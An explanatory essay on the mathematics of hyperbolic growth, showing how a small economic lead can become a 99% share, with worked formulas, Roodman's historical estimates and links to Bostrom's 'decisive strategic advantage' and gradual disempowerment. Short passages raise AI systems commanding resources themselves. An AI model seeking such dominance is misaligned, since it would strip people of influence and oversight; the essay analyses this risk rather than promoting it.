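# How long a small economic lead takes to become near-total dominance: calculating it from growth exponents and doubling times

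## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Economic growth compounds because an economy puts part of what it makes each year into machines, training and research, which let it make more the next year. When two economies grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, illustrates this with the United States and Britain. If American output is eight times British output and both grow at the same exponential rate, American output will still be eight times as large a century later. But if an economy's growth rate rises with its size, the larger economy grows faster, which widens its lead and speeds up its growth further, until it produces nearly everything. Simple arithmetic can estimate how long that takes, starting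 from a modest lead.

### Two economies under two rules

Take two economies that produce 60 and 40 units a year. Suppose first that both grow exponentially, which means at a fixed rate whatever their size, here 3% a year. Their doubling time is then also fixed. It equals the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by the growth rate, which comes to about 23 years. After one doubling the economies produce 120 and 80 units, and after a century about 1,205 and 803. The larger one has 60% of the total at every date.

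Now suppose each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, at 0.05% per unit of output. The economy with 60 units starts at 3%, as before, and the one with 40 units starts at 2%. When the leader reaches 120 units, it is growing at 6%, so its next doubling takes half as long as the first.

| Year | Both grow at 3% | Leader's share | Growth proportional to own size | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
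| 0 | 60 and 40 | 60% | 60 and 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 81 and 54 | 60% | 86 and 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 109 and 73 | 60% | 150 and 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 148 and 98 | 60% | 600 and 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 161 and 108 | 60% | 6,000 and 118 | 98% |

Two months after the last row, the leader produces 11,760 units and the follower 119, a ratio of 99 to 1. The leader's share rises by only nine percentage points in the first twenty years, and then most of the change comes within a decade. The follower grows throughout, nearly tripling its output, and ends up slightly richer than it would have been under the steady 3% rule. It follows the same growth path as the leader with a constant lag of 16 years and 8 months, but the leader's output grows by an increasing amount over that interval.

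The second rule is an example of hyperbolic growth. It gives the leader infinite output after 33 years and 4 months, which is called the blow-up time. No real economy reaches infinity, so the rule must fail before then. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), an analysis of twelve thousand years of world output for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, treats such infinities as a sign that a model has left the range in which it is accurate, not as proof that it was wrong inside that range. The leader in the example needs to grow only 196-fold, from 60 units to 11,760.

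Both rules are cases of one formula: growth rate = s × size^B. The constant s sets the overall speed, and the scale exponent B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. With B = 0, the growth rate is the same at every size, so growth is exponential. With B = 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, as in the right-hand half of the table. At an intermediate value such as B = 0.5, an economy has to be four times as large to grow twice as fast.

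Some writers keep the word "hyperbolic" for B = 1, while others use it for any B above 0. In a comment under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Roodman argued that the choice matters because evidence against B = 1 can be mistaken for evidence against accelerating growth in general, even though any exponent above 0 gives growth that speeds up and becomes infinite at a finite date. The wider sense is more useful here, since a leader pulls away under any positive exponent, though more slowly when the exponent is lower.

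### Why a larger economy might grow faster

It is not obvious that being larger makes something grow faster. A saver with twice the money earns twice the income at the same percentage return, so her fortune doubles no sooner than a smaller one. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a session of an online reading group, asked what makes an explosion in intelligence seem plausible when people expect steady exponential returns on money. One participant answered that modern growth looks steady only from the inside and would already look explosive to a premodern society.

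The standard economic answer uses returns to scale, the factor by which output rises when every input doubles. Returns are constant if output exactly doubles and increasing if it more than doubles. Roodman gives an example with four inputs (labour, capital, skills and technology), one unit of each, and an output of 1. Over a generation, the economy reinvests enough to double the first three inputs. This is like building a second copy of the economy, so output doubles to 2. If research has also doubled technology, every worker and machine produces twice as much, and output reaches 4. The next generation therefore has four times as much to reinvest, which raises each input from 2 units to 6. Tripling the inputs multiplies output by 3 × 3, from 4 to 36. By the same rule, output reaches 1,764 a generation later.

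If technology stays fixed in this example, output goes 1, 2, 4, 8, which is exponential growth. The acceleration comes entirely from technology, because one person's use of an idea does not stop anyone else from using it. Unlike a new machine, which serves one factory, a better design for the machine can be used in all of them, so the design is worth more when there are more factories. The conventional growth models economists have used since the 1950s avoid the acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a steady rate set outside the economy. Roodman objects that, under this assumption, a society's wealth has no effect on its rate of invention.

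The historical record gives the accelerating version some support. In the long-run estimates compiled in AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, growth rates rise roughly in line with the size of the world economy and span five orders of magnitude. The past half century fits less well, because growth has been slower and steadier than Roodman's model predicts.

AI matters here because it could restore a weakened feedback loop, in which extra output adds labour and the added labour produces more output. Richer societies no longer turn extra output into extra people, but they could turn it into computers and robots that do the work of people. Forethought bases its case on this loop, though it concedes that most economists do not expect advanced AI to speed up growth significantly.

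### Shares, odds and dominance

A share is one party's wealth or output as a fraction of the total. Shares are easy to read but clumsy to calculate with, because they crowd together near 100%. It is easier to calculate with odds, which are the leader's size divided by the combined size of everyone else. A 60% share is odds of 1.5 to 1, 90% is 9 to 1, and 99% is 99 to 1. The share equals the odds divided by the odds plus one.

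Growth multiplies the odds by the leader's growth factor divided by that of the rest. In the example, the leader grows 196-fold and the follower 2.97-fold, so the odds rise 66-fold, from 1.5 to 99. Under the 3% rule, the two factors are equal at every date, so the odds stay constant.

With more than two parties, the leader's odds against all its rivals combined differ from its lead ratio over any single rival. A leader with 60 units facing forty rivals of one unit each has odds of 1.5 to 1 against the rest of the world, but a lead ratio of 60 to 1 over each rival. If each rival's growth depends on its own size, the leader pulls away much sooner than it would from a single rival with 40 units.

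Dominance here means a share of 99%. The threshold is a convention, and under hyperbolic growth its exact level hardly affects the date. The leader in the example passes 90% after 31 years and 3 months, 99% after 33 years and 2 months, and 99.9% less than two months later. However, its economy must grow 16-fold to reach 90%, 196-fold to reach 99% and about 2,000-fold to reach 99.9%, so the threshold matters a great deal to anyone who doubts that growth can continue for long.

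A project that starts far behind must grow by a very large factor to reach any threshold of dominance. In the 2014 reading group, participants discussed whether a project with a budget of a billion dollars could outcompete the world by becoming 10,000 times as productive. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, pointed out that it would then have only a modest fraction of total output. Its $10 trillion would be roughly 12% of the total if the rest of the world produced about $74 trillion, Roodman's figure for 2019 in 1990 dollars. To hold 99% while the rest of the world did not grow, the project would have to grow by a factor of more than seven million.

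### From strategic advantage to economic share

The concern with near-total shares goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that such an advantage is relative to its time, because a technology that someone could have conquered the world with in the year 1000 might achieve nothing today. Bostrom's readers tended to think of conquest, and in the book's reading group they argued over Cortés and Pizarro and over whether the United States could have used its first atomic bombs to dominate the Soviet Union.

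Forethought asks in its essay whether a country could reach near-total dominance through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking an international norm. Answering this economic version of the question requires a calculation rather than the war game that the military version requires.

However, economic dominance is not the same as Bostrom's concept. A share well below 99% might be enough for domination; one participant in the reading group suggested that it would be enough to outmatch the world's armies, which are a small part of the world economy. Even a very large share might not be enough. Christiano thought governments were more likely to seize an economically dominant firm's assets than the firm was to get away with seizing theirs. The 99% threshold is best read as a measure of how unequally resources are distributed. What the owner of that share could do also depends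 on law and force.

### Whose wealth, when every AI obeys its owner

Here, a principal is a person, firm or state that owns wealth and decides how much of its income to reinvest. The word comes from the economics of delegation, where a principal is someone for whom an agent acts. A group of countries or investors can count as one principal, but only while its members decide together.

Much of the work on AI risk concerns agents that turn against their principals. But even if every AI system does what its owner asks, the distribution of wealth can still shift without limit. Wages currently limit this shift. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, put labour's part of American output at around 60% for over a century, and this income goes to people whether or not they own anything. If AI labour replaces human labour, they argue, money will by default cease to flow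 mainly to workers. Income then comes from what a principal already owns, and next year's shares of wealth depend on this year's shares and on how fast each fortune grows.

They also worry about AI systems that come to command resources themselves, and they argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient to prevent this. But one of their scenarios, relative disempowerment, could happen with obedient AI too. In it, people keep or even increase their purchasing power while their influence on economic decisions shrinks. The follower in the table is in that position, since its output has tripled but makes up only 1% of the total. Taxes and redistribution could interrupt the process, as could the leader choosing to spend its income instead of reinvesting it. Otherwise, even if every machine obeys its principal, growth determines how much machinery each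 principal has.

### Three inputs and two checks

A formula gives the date of dominance from the scale exponent B, the current doubling time and the lead. The exponent is the hardest to estimate, and the evidence for it comes from two separate sources, the long-run history of economic growth and the returns to AI research. The dates are proportional to the current doubling time. If the leader in the example initially doubled every year instead of every 23 years, each date in the table would come 23 times sooner, and the leader's share would rise from 60% to 99% in about seventeen months. The lead determines how much the leader must grow before the rest of the world becomes negligible.

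The calculated date holds only if each principal's growth depends on that principal's own size. If the two economies trade freely and share every invention, their combined total of 100 units drives the growth of both. Both then start at 5% a year and accelerate together towards the same blow-up time. Growth is still hyperbolic, but the split stays at 60:40. The calculation therefore has to separate the own-scale exponent b, the part of B that comes from a principal's own size, from the part that everyone shares. It also has to check how much of its income each principal reinvests.

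The last thing to check is whether growth can continue for long enough. A leader that has to expand 196-fold may run out of energy, materials or new ideas first, and if growth in the example stopped after a tenfold expansion, the leader would hold 86%. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of human disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. Any forecast of dominance through growth makes the same assumption, at least until the required expansion is complete.

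## From an exponent, a doubling time and a lead to a date

The economies of 60 and 40 units had a scale exponent of 1, which keeps the arithmetic simple enough for a table. Other exponents need the general equation, which Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes as

dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of the economy or fortune, and dy/dt is the amount it gains per unit of time. Dividing both sides by y gives back the formula growth rate = s × y^B. Roodman credits the equation to von Foerster, Mora and Amiot. In 1960 they fitted it to two thousand years of world population and projected that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

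### Solving the equation

To find the size at any date, gather the terms in y on one side, which gives y^(−1−B) dy = s dt, and integrate both sides from the starting size y0 at time 0. The result is

y^(−B) = y0^(−B) − s × B × t

In words, the quantity y^(−B) falls by the same amount every year. When B = 1, this quantity is simply one divided by the size. A large size corresponds to a small value of y^(−B) and an infinite size to zero, so the blow-up time is the date at which the falling line reaches zero:

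blow-up time = y0^(−B) / (s × B) = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

The two forms are equal because the current growth rate is s × y0^B. Since the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the growth rate, one divided by the growth rate is 1.44 doubling times. This gives the most convenient version:

blow-up time = 1.44 × current doubling time / B

With B = 1 and growth of 3% a year, the blow-up time is 1/0.03, or 33 years and 4 months, as in the earlier table. With B = 0.55, Roodman's preferred estimate for the world economy, it is about 61 years.

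The exponent B is a pure number, so all the information about speed is in the current doubling time. *Hyperbolic takeoff*, an essay that applies the same equation to advanced AI, argues that if human history had run a thousand times faster, an observer would still estimate the same exponent from it. A forecaster can therefore take the exponent from one system and the doubling time from another, but this assumes that the two systems share an exponent, which the arithmetic cannot test.

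The solution can also give the size as a multiple of the starting size:

size / starting size = (1 − t / blow-up time)^(−1/B)

Most of the growth comes very late. At B = 0.55, an economy has grown only 3.5-fold after half of the blow-up time, 66-fold after nine tenths of it and about 4,300-fold after 99%. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a hyperbola might therefore fit over a very large range of sizes even if it fits for only a short time.

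### What happens to the follower

Suppose now that a leader of size L and a follower of size F obey the equation with the same s and the same B, each growing according to its own size. Then L^(−B) and F^(−B) both fall by s × B every year, and the difference between them never changes:

F^(−B) − L^(−B) = constant

This determines the follower's final size. In the earlier example, 1/F − 1/L stays at 1/40 − 1/60 = 1/120. As the leader's size goes to infinity, 1/L goes to zero, so the follower approaches 120 units, three times its starting size. At lower exponents the follower grows more before the leader's size becomes infinite. With B = 0.55 and the same starting sizes, it grows almost 19-fold. If the leader instead starts three times as large as the follower, with the same exponent, the follower grows only about fourfold.

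The follower's blow-up time comes later than the leader's because the follower is currently growing more slowly. At B = 0.55 and a lead ratio of 1.5, the follower grows at 80% of the leader's rate, so its blow-up time is 25% longer. The leader becomes dominant in the interval between the two dates.

The same equation describes systems of molecules that need each other's help to replicate, which the chemist Manfred Eigen and his colleague Peter Schuster studied as hypercycles. Kamimura and Kaneko (2017), in *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network*, use their argument to compare three kinds of growth. If growth is slower than exponential, rare molecules can always gain ground and all types coexist. If it is exponential, the type with the highest rate constant takes over, however rare it was at first. If it is faster than exponential, a type that is already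 dominant keeps out newcomers, even those with a higher rate constant, which is called "survival of the first". *The monetary growth order* (2012) draws the economic parallel and attributes the same kind of selection to increasing returns.

The larger party does not always win. Kamimura and Kaneko show that when two chemical types have different rate constants and B = 1, the winner is the one with the greater product of starting size and rate constant, which is its current growth rate. For any positive exponent that both parties share, the party growing faster today also reaches infinity first, because the blow-up time is 1 / (B × current growth rate). Size helps a leader only by raising its growth rate, so a follower two thirds as large can still win if its s is higher, for instance because it reinvests more of its income. It needs an s more than 50% higher at B = 1, more than 25% higher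 at B = 0.55, and only a little over 4% higher at B = 0.1. When the exponent is low, a small difference in thrift or efficiency can therefore outweigh a substantial lead in size. The formulas that follow assume that s is the same for both.

### The time to a given lead ratio

Let R0 be the lead ratio today, R the ratio whose date is wanted, and x the fraction of the leader's blow-up time that has passed. It helps to measure both sizes in units of the leader's starting size. Then L^(−B) starts at 1 and has fallen to 1 − x, while F^(−B) starts at R0^B and has fallen to R0^B − x. Dividing the second by the first gives the lead ratio raised to the power B:

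R^B = (R0^B − x) / (1 − x)

Solving for x gives

x = (R^B − R0^B) / (R^B − 1)

Dividing the top and bottom by R0^B puts this in a form that is easier to interpret. Write K = (R/R0)^B and q = R0^(−B). Then

time to ratio R = blow-up time × (K − 1) / (K − q)

K measures how far the ratio still has to rise, and q is the follower's current growth rate as a fraction of the leader's. If the leader already has the ratio R, then K = 1 and the time is zero. As R grows without limit, the fraction approaches 1 and the time approaches the blow-up time.

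Here is the whole calculation for B = 0.55, a starting ratio of 1.5 (a 60% share against a single rival) and a target of 99 to 1:

1. The blow-up time is 1.443 / 0.55 = 2.62 current doubling times.
2. The follower's relative growth rate is q = 1.5^(−0.55) = 0.800.
3. The ratio has to rise 66-fold, from 1.5 to 99, so K = 66^0.55 = 10.02.
4. The fraction of the blow-up time is (10.02 − 1) / (10.02 − 0.80) = 0.978.
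5. The time to dominance is 0.978 × 2.62 = 2.57 current doubling times.

If the leader's output now doubles every 23 years, the leader reaches near-total dominance in 59 years. If it now doubles every year, this takes about two years and seven months. In either case, the leader's output grows about 1,060-fold over the period and the follower's grows 16-fold.

The doubling time in the formula is the leader's own. Under exponential growth, it would not matter whose doubling time one used because, as Roodman notes, when two populations grow at the same rate, their union does too. Under the hyperbolic equation, the parts of an economy grow at different rates. If the leader has 60 units, its rival has 40 and B = 0.55, the combined economy grows at 92% of the leader's rate. So if the combined economy doubles every 23 years, the doubling time to use for the leader is about 21 years.

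### How much each input moves the date

The next table repeats the calculation for three exponents and four leads, with a target of 99 to 1. Times are in units of the leader's current doubling time, so if that is one year, they are in years.

| Scale exponent B | Blow-up time | Lead ratio 1.1 | Lead ratio 1.5 | Lead ratio 3 | Lead ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.4 | 14.2 | 13.4 | 11.6 | 8.0 |
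| 0.55 | 2.62 | 2.61 | 2.57 | 2.43 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.41 | 1.31 |

The size of the lead hardly changes the date at the two higher exponents. At B = 0.55, a leader 10% ahead of its rival reaches 99 to 1 only 2% later than one 50% ahead, and a tenfold lead brings the date forward by only about a fifth. A smaller lead requires far more growth, but under hyperbolic growth the extra growth happens just before the blow-up. A leader 1% ahead has to grow about a million-fold, compared with 1,060-fold for one 50% ahead, but at B = 0.55 this adds only 2% to the time.

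At B = 0.1, growth is close to exponential and the lead matters more. A lead of 3 instead of 1.5 shortens the time by almost two doubling times out of thirteen. The times in this row are so long, and the required expansions so large (about 300 billion-fold at a lead of 1.5), that the row mainly shows how weak the effect of size is at such exponents. When B is zero, the ratio never changes, so the formula has no finite answer.

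The exponent B affects the date much more than the lead does, because the blow-up time is inversely proportional to B. Roodman's estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. One standard error below that, B = 0.5 gives 2.81 doubling times, and one above, B = 0.6 gives 2.36. Either change moves the date by more than the difference between a lead of 1.1 and a lead of 2. An error of 30% in the doubling time changes the time until that date by 30%.

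Splitting the opposition into many small rivals brings the date forward only slightly. If the leader with 60 units faces forty rivals of one unit each, it must grow from 60 times the size of each rival to 3,960 times (99 × 40) to hold 99% of the total. At B = 0.55, the formula gives 2.39 doubling times for this, compared with 2.57 against a single rival of 40 units. The leader's share rises earlier when its opponents are divided, but it still gains the last few percentage points only once its own growth has accelerated.

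### The lag between leader and follower

The same dates can also be calculated from the lag, the time by which one party trails another. This is often easier because people tend to know how many months or years one party is behind, not the ratio of their sizes. Ord writes the time needed to grow from one size to another as an integral, which adds up how long each small step takes at the growth rate for that size. The total depends only on the starting and ending sizes. A follower under the same growth law therefore takes as long as the leader did to grow between any two sizes, so its lag is the same at every size.

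The lead ratio at any date is then the leader's current size divided by its size one lag ago, which is its growth factor over that lag. A ratio of 99 to 1 takes log2(99) ≈ 6.6 doublings, so the leader dominates when it doubles 6.6 times within a single lag. If it doubles only once, it is twice as large as the follower.

*The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth after AI*, a post about poor countries in an AI-driven boom, compares an economic lead to a cyclist's lead on a descent. The leader starts downhill first and speeds up, so a fixed gap in time becomes a growing gap in distance, even if everyone pedals equally hard.

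For the hyperbolic equation the lag follows from the current lead:

lag = blow-up time × (R0^B − 1)

With B = 0.55 and R0 = 1.5, this gives 0.66 of a current doubling time. In the earlier example, with B = 1, it is half of 33 years and 4 months, which is the lag of 16 years and 8 months found there. The time to any ratio R also takes a simpler form:

time to ratio R = blow-up time − lag / (R^B − 1)

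For 99 to 1 at B = 0.55, the divisor is 11.5, so the leader becomes dominant when the time left before the blow-up is about a twelfth of the lag. At B = 1, the divisor is 98, and the leader becomes dominant only when the time left is about a hundredth of the lag.

If a leader's output doubles in one year at its current rate and its rival is six months behind, the blow-up time is 2.62 years, and the leader reaches 99 to 1 about 16 days earlier, after 2.58 years. Reaching that ratio requires 6.6 doublings in the last six months, an average of one every 28 days. Because growth is accelerating, output would be doubling every six days at the moment of dominance. This requirement is clear from the lag rule but not from the blow-up formula. If physical limits prevent the leader's economy from doubling in less than three months, for example, a six-month lag can never produce a ratio above 4 to 1,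 which is a share of 80%.

Forethought's requirement for countries is milder, because countries are usually many years apart. Forethought estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to become the vast majority of the world economy. The example gives a similar figure, since 6.6 doublings in a lag of 16 years and 8 months take two and a half years each. Forethought thinks output could double in a matter of weeks at the limit of technology.

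A very short lag can be enough if the quantity grows very fast. In the comments under Forethought's essay on the forum LessWrong, its author considered a software intelligence explosion (a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress from better software alone) as fast as the one in the scenario *AI 2027*. A project six months behind would then trail by about six orders of magnitude in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency. That million-fold gap is about 20 doublings in six months, or one every nine days. But this is a lead in AI capability, not in wealth. A lead in factories and machines depends on how fast physical capital doubles, and the author found it hard to know whether that would take less than three months by then.

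The lag rule holds for the hyperbolic equation and for any other law that makes growth depend only on a principal's own size, as long as both principals follow the same law. Ord describes an alternative in which output y grows in proportion to y × log(y), so growth accelerates forever but output never becomes infinite. The follower still trails by a constant lag, and the lead ratio still eventually passes any value. The logarithm of that ratio rises in proportion to the growth rate, so going from 1.5 to 99 requires the leader's growth rate to rise about elevenfold. Dominance therefore requires growth that keeps speeding up, but not a singularity. Ord also argues that real feedback loops run in discrete turns of finite length, which rules out a true singularity unless the turns shrink towards zero. The lag also stays constant with discrete turns if both principals go through the same ones.

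With a fixed delay, a lead keeps widening only while growth keeps accelerating. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença 2026), the technical note behind the cycling comparison, supposes that automation raises growth in frontier economies from 2% to 18% a year over 15 years. It compares two paths for the same developing economy, one that gets the boost at once and one that gets it ten years late. The logarithm of the ratio between the two incomes equals the growth boost added up over the last ten years. Once growth has stopped accelerating on both paths, this sum is 16 percentage points times ten years, or 1.6, and the ratio stays at e^1.6, or 4.95. For the same delay to produce a ratio of 99 to 1, the boost would have to be about 46 percentage points.

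This model also shows how to estimate a lag without knowing the size of either economy. In it, a poorer economy automates a task once machines become cheaper there than workers, and the cost of machines falls steadily. The lag is the time machine costs take to halve, multiplied by the number of halvings needed to offset the poorer economy's higher ratio of machine costs to labour costs. If that ratio is ten times as high as in the richer economy and machine costs halve every three years, the lag is about ten years.

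Historically, followers have often failed to follow the leader's path. Rasmus Andersen, commenting on a draft of the post on catch-up growth, pointed out that Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, and that many countries never completed the earlier industrial revolutions. The post's author conceded that assuming a merely delayed copy of the leader's path was probably too optimistic. A follower that has a lower s, or that stalls, falls behind faster than the lag rule predicts, so the leader becomes dominant sooner. Copying the leader's technology would shrink the lag and delay dominance.

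### Measuring the current doubling time

When growth is accelerating, nobody can observe the current doubling time directly, because the growth rate changes during any doubling they measure. The last doubling took longer than the current doubling time, and the next will be shorter.

| Scale exponent B | Length of the next doubling | Length of the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
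| 0.55 | 0.83 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.44 |

*Both lengths are in current doubling times.*

Entering a forecast such as "output will double within a year" as the current doubling time makes every date too early, by 17% at B = 0.55. Entering the length of the last doubling makes every date too late, by 22% at the same B. Running the equation forward for the doubling time entered exposes the first error. If that figure was meant as the length of the next doubling, the economy should exactly double in that time, but at B = 0.55 it grows 2.4-fold.

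If the next doubling will take N years, the blow-up comes after N / (1 − 2^(−B)) years. If the last doubling took P years, it comes after P / (2^B − 1) years. For N = 1 and B = 0.55, the ratio reaches 99 to 1 after 3.09 years and the blow-up comes after 3.15 years, not 2.62.

Ord retells an example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff that shows the mistake clearly. Suppose AI researchers run on the computers they design, so that each doubling of computing speed halves the time to the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third six months, and the whole series ends after four years. The exponent is 1. Putting two years into the formula as the current doubling time gives a blow-up after 2.9 years. On a continuous growth curve through the same doublings, the current doubling time at the start is 2.8 years, and 1.44 × 2.8 gives the correct answer of four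 years.

The same confusion can arise with published figures. In one scenario in *Hyperbolic takeoff*, after AI that can replace human researchers arrives, world output first doubles in about 70 days and the singularity comes in about eight months. The 70 days are the length of the first doubling, so a reader who treated them as the current doubling time and applied B = 0.55 would put the singularity more than a month too early.

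Annual growth figures also need to be converted to continuous rates. Output that rises by 30% over a year grows at a continuous rate of ln(1.3), or 26%, and doubles in 2.6 years. Dividing 0.693 by 0.30 without the conversion gives 2.3 years. The error is negligible at 3% growth but serious at the rates in forecasts of an automated economy.

### Exponential formulas on an accelerating path

A more serious mistake is to calculate the date with the ordinary formulas for compound growth, which assume a constant rate. People usually do this in one of two ways. The first is to multiply the number of doublings the leader needs by the current doubling time. At B = 0.55 and a lead of 1.5, the leader has to grow 1,060-fold, or about ten doublings, so this method gives ten current doubling times instead of 2.6. The second is to calculate how long today's difference between the two growth rates would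 take to raise the ratio from 1.5 to 99. In the same case, this gives about 30 current doubling times. In the example with B = 1, where the leader starts at 3% a year and the follower at 2%, the second method gives 419 years instead of the correct 33.

This second form of the error is especially easy to make, since the growth rates of two countries or companies are often the only data available and a one-point gap looks harmless. Substituting the size at the predicted date into the formula growth rate = s × size^B reveals the error. When the leader in the worked example reaches 99 to 1, it is growing 46 times as fast as at the start, so using the starting rate throughout contradicts the assumed exponent.

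A graph of past sizes can also show the blow-up time. Under exponential growth, the logarithm of size plotted against time is a straight line, and under hyperbolic growth it curves upwards. If growth is hyperbolic, size^(−B) plotted against time falls in a straight line that would reach zero at the blow-up time. Kamimura and Kaneko checked their simulated molecules this way, plotting the inverse of the number of molecules because their exponent was 1. When replication was rare, the inverse fell in a straight line, as the equation implies, and the number rose steeply until the molecules filled the grid. When replication was frequent, new molecules had room only at the edge of the growing cluster, and the number rose roughly as the square of time, which is slower than exponential growth.

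## Taking the exponent from the long-run history of economic growth

In Roodman's historical series, gross world product (the world economy's total output) rose by about a quarter between 10,000 and 5000 BCE and doubled between 2000 and 2019. From the first period to the second, the growth rate rose about 780-fold while the economy became about 29,000 times larger. Since 29,000^0.65 is about 780, this comparison gives a scale exponent B of 0.65. A serious estimate uses all the observations in between, which requires choosing how to treat plagues, wars and bad data. Published estimates run from about 0.4 to 1.4.

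### Population and exponents near 1

The earliest estimates used population, because for most of history it was a fair measure of the size of the economy. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so better techniques increased the population rather than living standards.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted the hyperbolic equation to 24 estimates of world population, the latest of them for 1958, as Willms recounts in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. Taagepera (2014), in *A world population growth model*, gives their result as

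population = 179 billion / (2026.9 − year)^0.99

The power is 1/B, so B is about 1.01. The date 2026.9 falls in November 2026. One year before then, the equation gives a population of 179 billion, more than twenty times the real number.

The equation nevertheless looked accurate for decades. Willms notes that in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, population was still above the equation's prediction. By then, however, it was growing too slowly. The equation requires annual growth of 0.99 divided by the years remaining, which was 3% in 1994, but actual growth was about 1.5%. Growth had peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and fallen below the required rate in the mid-1970s. Population stayed above the prediction for about twenty years after that because it had grown faster than required during the post-war boom. By 2019 the equation gave 23 billion people, while the world had 7.6 billion.

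The exponent also depends on the period chosen. Taagepera found that the best fit to the years 400 to 1900 has a power of 0.70, which makes B 1.43 and puts the blow-up in 1980. This curve stays within 5% of the average population estimates except for surges in 1200–1300 and 1850 and the shortfall after the Black Death. Fits that included data from after 1900 gave later blow-up dates, between 2005 and 2027, because growth had already started to depart from the curve. Taagepera then added a ceiling to the equation, which makes population level off at 10.2 billion. The two versions differ by less than 0.8% until 1900, so a forecaster in 1900 could not have used the data to tell whether population would grow without limit or level off.

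An exponent of 1 has a simple explanation. Suppose that technology improves at a rate proportional to population^m and that population grows at a rate proportional to some power of technology. Taagepera shows that technology then drops out of the equations, and population grows at a rate proportional to population^m. The value of m is 1 if only the number of potential innovators matters, and higher if exchanges between them also matter.

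In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer estimated B using a similar theory and a population series reaching back a million years. As Roodman describes the method, Kremer assumed that income per person stayed at subsistence and tested how well population at each date explained the growth rate until the next. His estimate was 1.03, so the growth rate was roughly proportional to population. With data only up to 1960, before the worldwide fall in fertility, the estimate was 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11.

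### Why Roodman adds noise

Roodman prefers output to population because he considers it a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. His series multiplies population by income per person, starting with 4 million people at $400 a year in 10,000 BCE. His equation adds two terms to the hyperbolic one:

dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

Y is gross world product, δ is depreciation (a steady loss of productive capacity), and dW is a random shock at every instant. The constant σ sets the size of the shocks.

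Roodman added the shocks for several reasons. A plague or an early invention changes the size of the economy, and under the hyperbolic equation this changes all later growth. Kremer's method attaches a separate error to each observation, which leaves out this lasting effect. Roodman's historical data are also very unevenly spaced, with the first two observations 5,000 years apart and the last two nine years apart. An equation that applies from instant to instant can handle any spacing. When he simulated histories with a known B of 0.55, estimates from a method like Kremer's had a standard deviation of 0.136, against 0.05 for his own. He also hoped that randomness would make an infinite economy possible instead of inevitable.

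Starting from output in 2019, the fitted equation gives a probability of about 1 in 10^69 that growth never explodes. The median explosion year is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Noise makes the timing vary more in simulations that start from 10,000 BCE. Of twenty such simulations, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others have still not exploded by 5000 CE. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

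Roodman fitted four versions of the data:

| Start of series | Data after 1950 | B | Standard error | Median blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | yearly | 0.52 | 0.03 | 2060 |
| 1 million BCE | every ten years | 0.63 | 0.04 | 2041 |
| 10,000 BCE | yearly | 0.43 | 0.04 | 2073 |
| 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.55 | 0.05 | 2047 |

He mildly prefers the last because its series starts after language emerged, which let ideas spread in a new way, and because its ten-year spacing smooths out short cycles that could bias B downwards. But the standard error of 0.05 on this estimate understates the uncertainty, since the choice of data alone moves B from 0.43 to 0.63.

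The same method applied to population since 10,000 BCE gives B = 0.56, about half of Kremer's 1.03. In Roodman's simulations, a method like Kremer's overestimated B by only 0.02 on average, so the gap probably comes more from the data, including Kremer's much longer series, than from bias in Kremer's method.

### What the fit test shows

Because Roodman's model is stochastic, it can be tested against the data in a way that a fitted curve cannot. Given one observation, it predicts a probability distribution for the next. If the model is right, each actual value is equally likely to fall at any percentile of its predicted distribution, and that percentile is independent of the previous one. Roodman tested both conditions. He found no significant departure from an even spread of percentiles (p = 0.49), although he notes that with only 35 observations the test may be too weak to detect one. The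 percentiles are clearly not independent (p = 0.007).

In his plainer account of the work, he describes refitting the model repeatedly, each time using only the data available before a given date. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions, and 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though by then the model had early industrial growth in its data. The four percentiles since 1990 are all low. Nineteenth-century growth was therefore faster than the earlier data implied, and recent growth has been slower than the model predicts. These runs of high and low values also make the standard error less trustworthy, because it assumes independent shocks.

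### The 2047 date against observed growth

The formula blow-up time = 1 / (B × current growth rate) can also be solved for the growth rate. If the blow-up comes in 2047, 28 years after 2019, and B is 0.55, the economy should have been growing at 6.5% a year in 2019. It doubled between 2000 and 2019, which corresponds to 3.6% a year. With 3.6% as the 2019 growth rate, the blow-up comes about 50 years later, in 2069.

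The gap arises because expected growth in Roodman's model depends only on the economy's present size. The model treats thirty years of slow growth as chance and predicts an immediate return to the average rate for an economy of that size. This check ignores his noise and depreciation terms, but they do not explain the gap. Depreciation is only 0.003% a year, and his fitted parameters give average growth of about 7% at the size of the 2019 economy.

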